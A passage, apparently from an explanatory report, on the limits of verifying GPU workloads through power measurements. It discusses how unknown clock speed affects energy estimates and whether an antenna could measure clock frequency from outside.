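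Re-running also requires the operator to hand over the model and the data, which gives up much of the privacy that makes power measurements attractive. The verifier must also know the GPU's clock speed, because a slower clock allows a lower voltage, which reduces the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that clock speed could change this energy by a factor of about 1.5, but they couldn't set the clock on their machines to measure it. If the clock speed is unknown, the limit for 8-bit work stays at about 1 even after a re-run.

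They say no method of verifying the clock speed is ready for use. The GPU could report it, but that reading would need the same protection as all the others. An antenna might be able to measure it from outside, since Horvath and colleagues picked up signals near an RTX 4090's core clock frequency from a metre away. But a rack contains many GPUs close together, each with its own clock, so their signals may be hard to tell apart.
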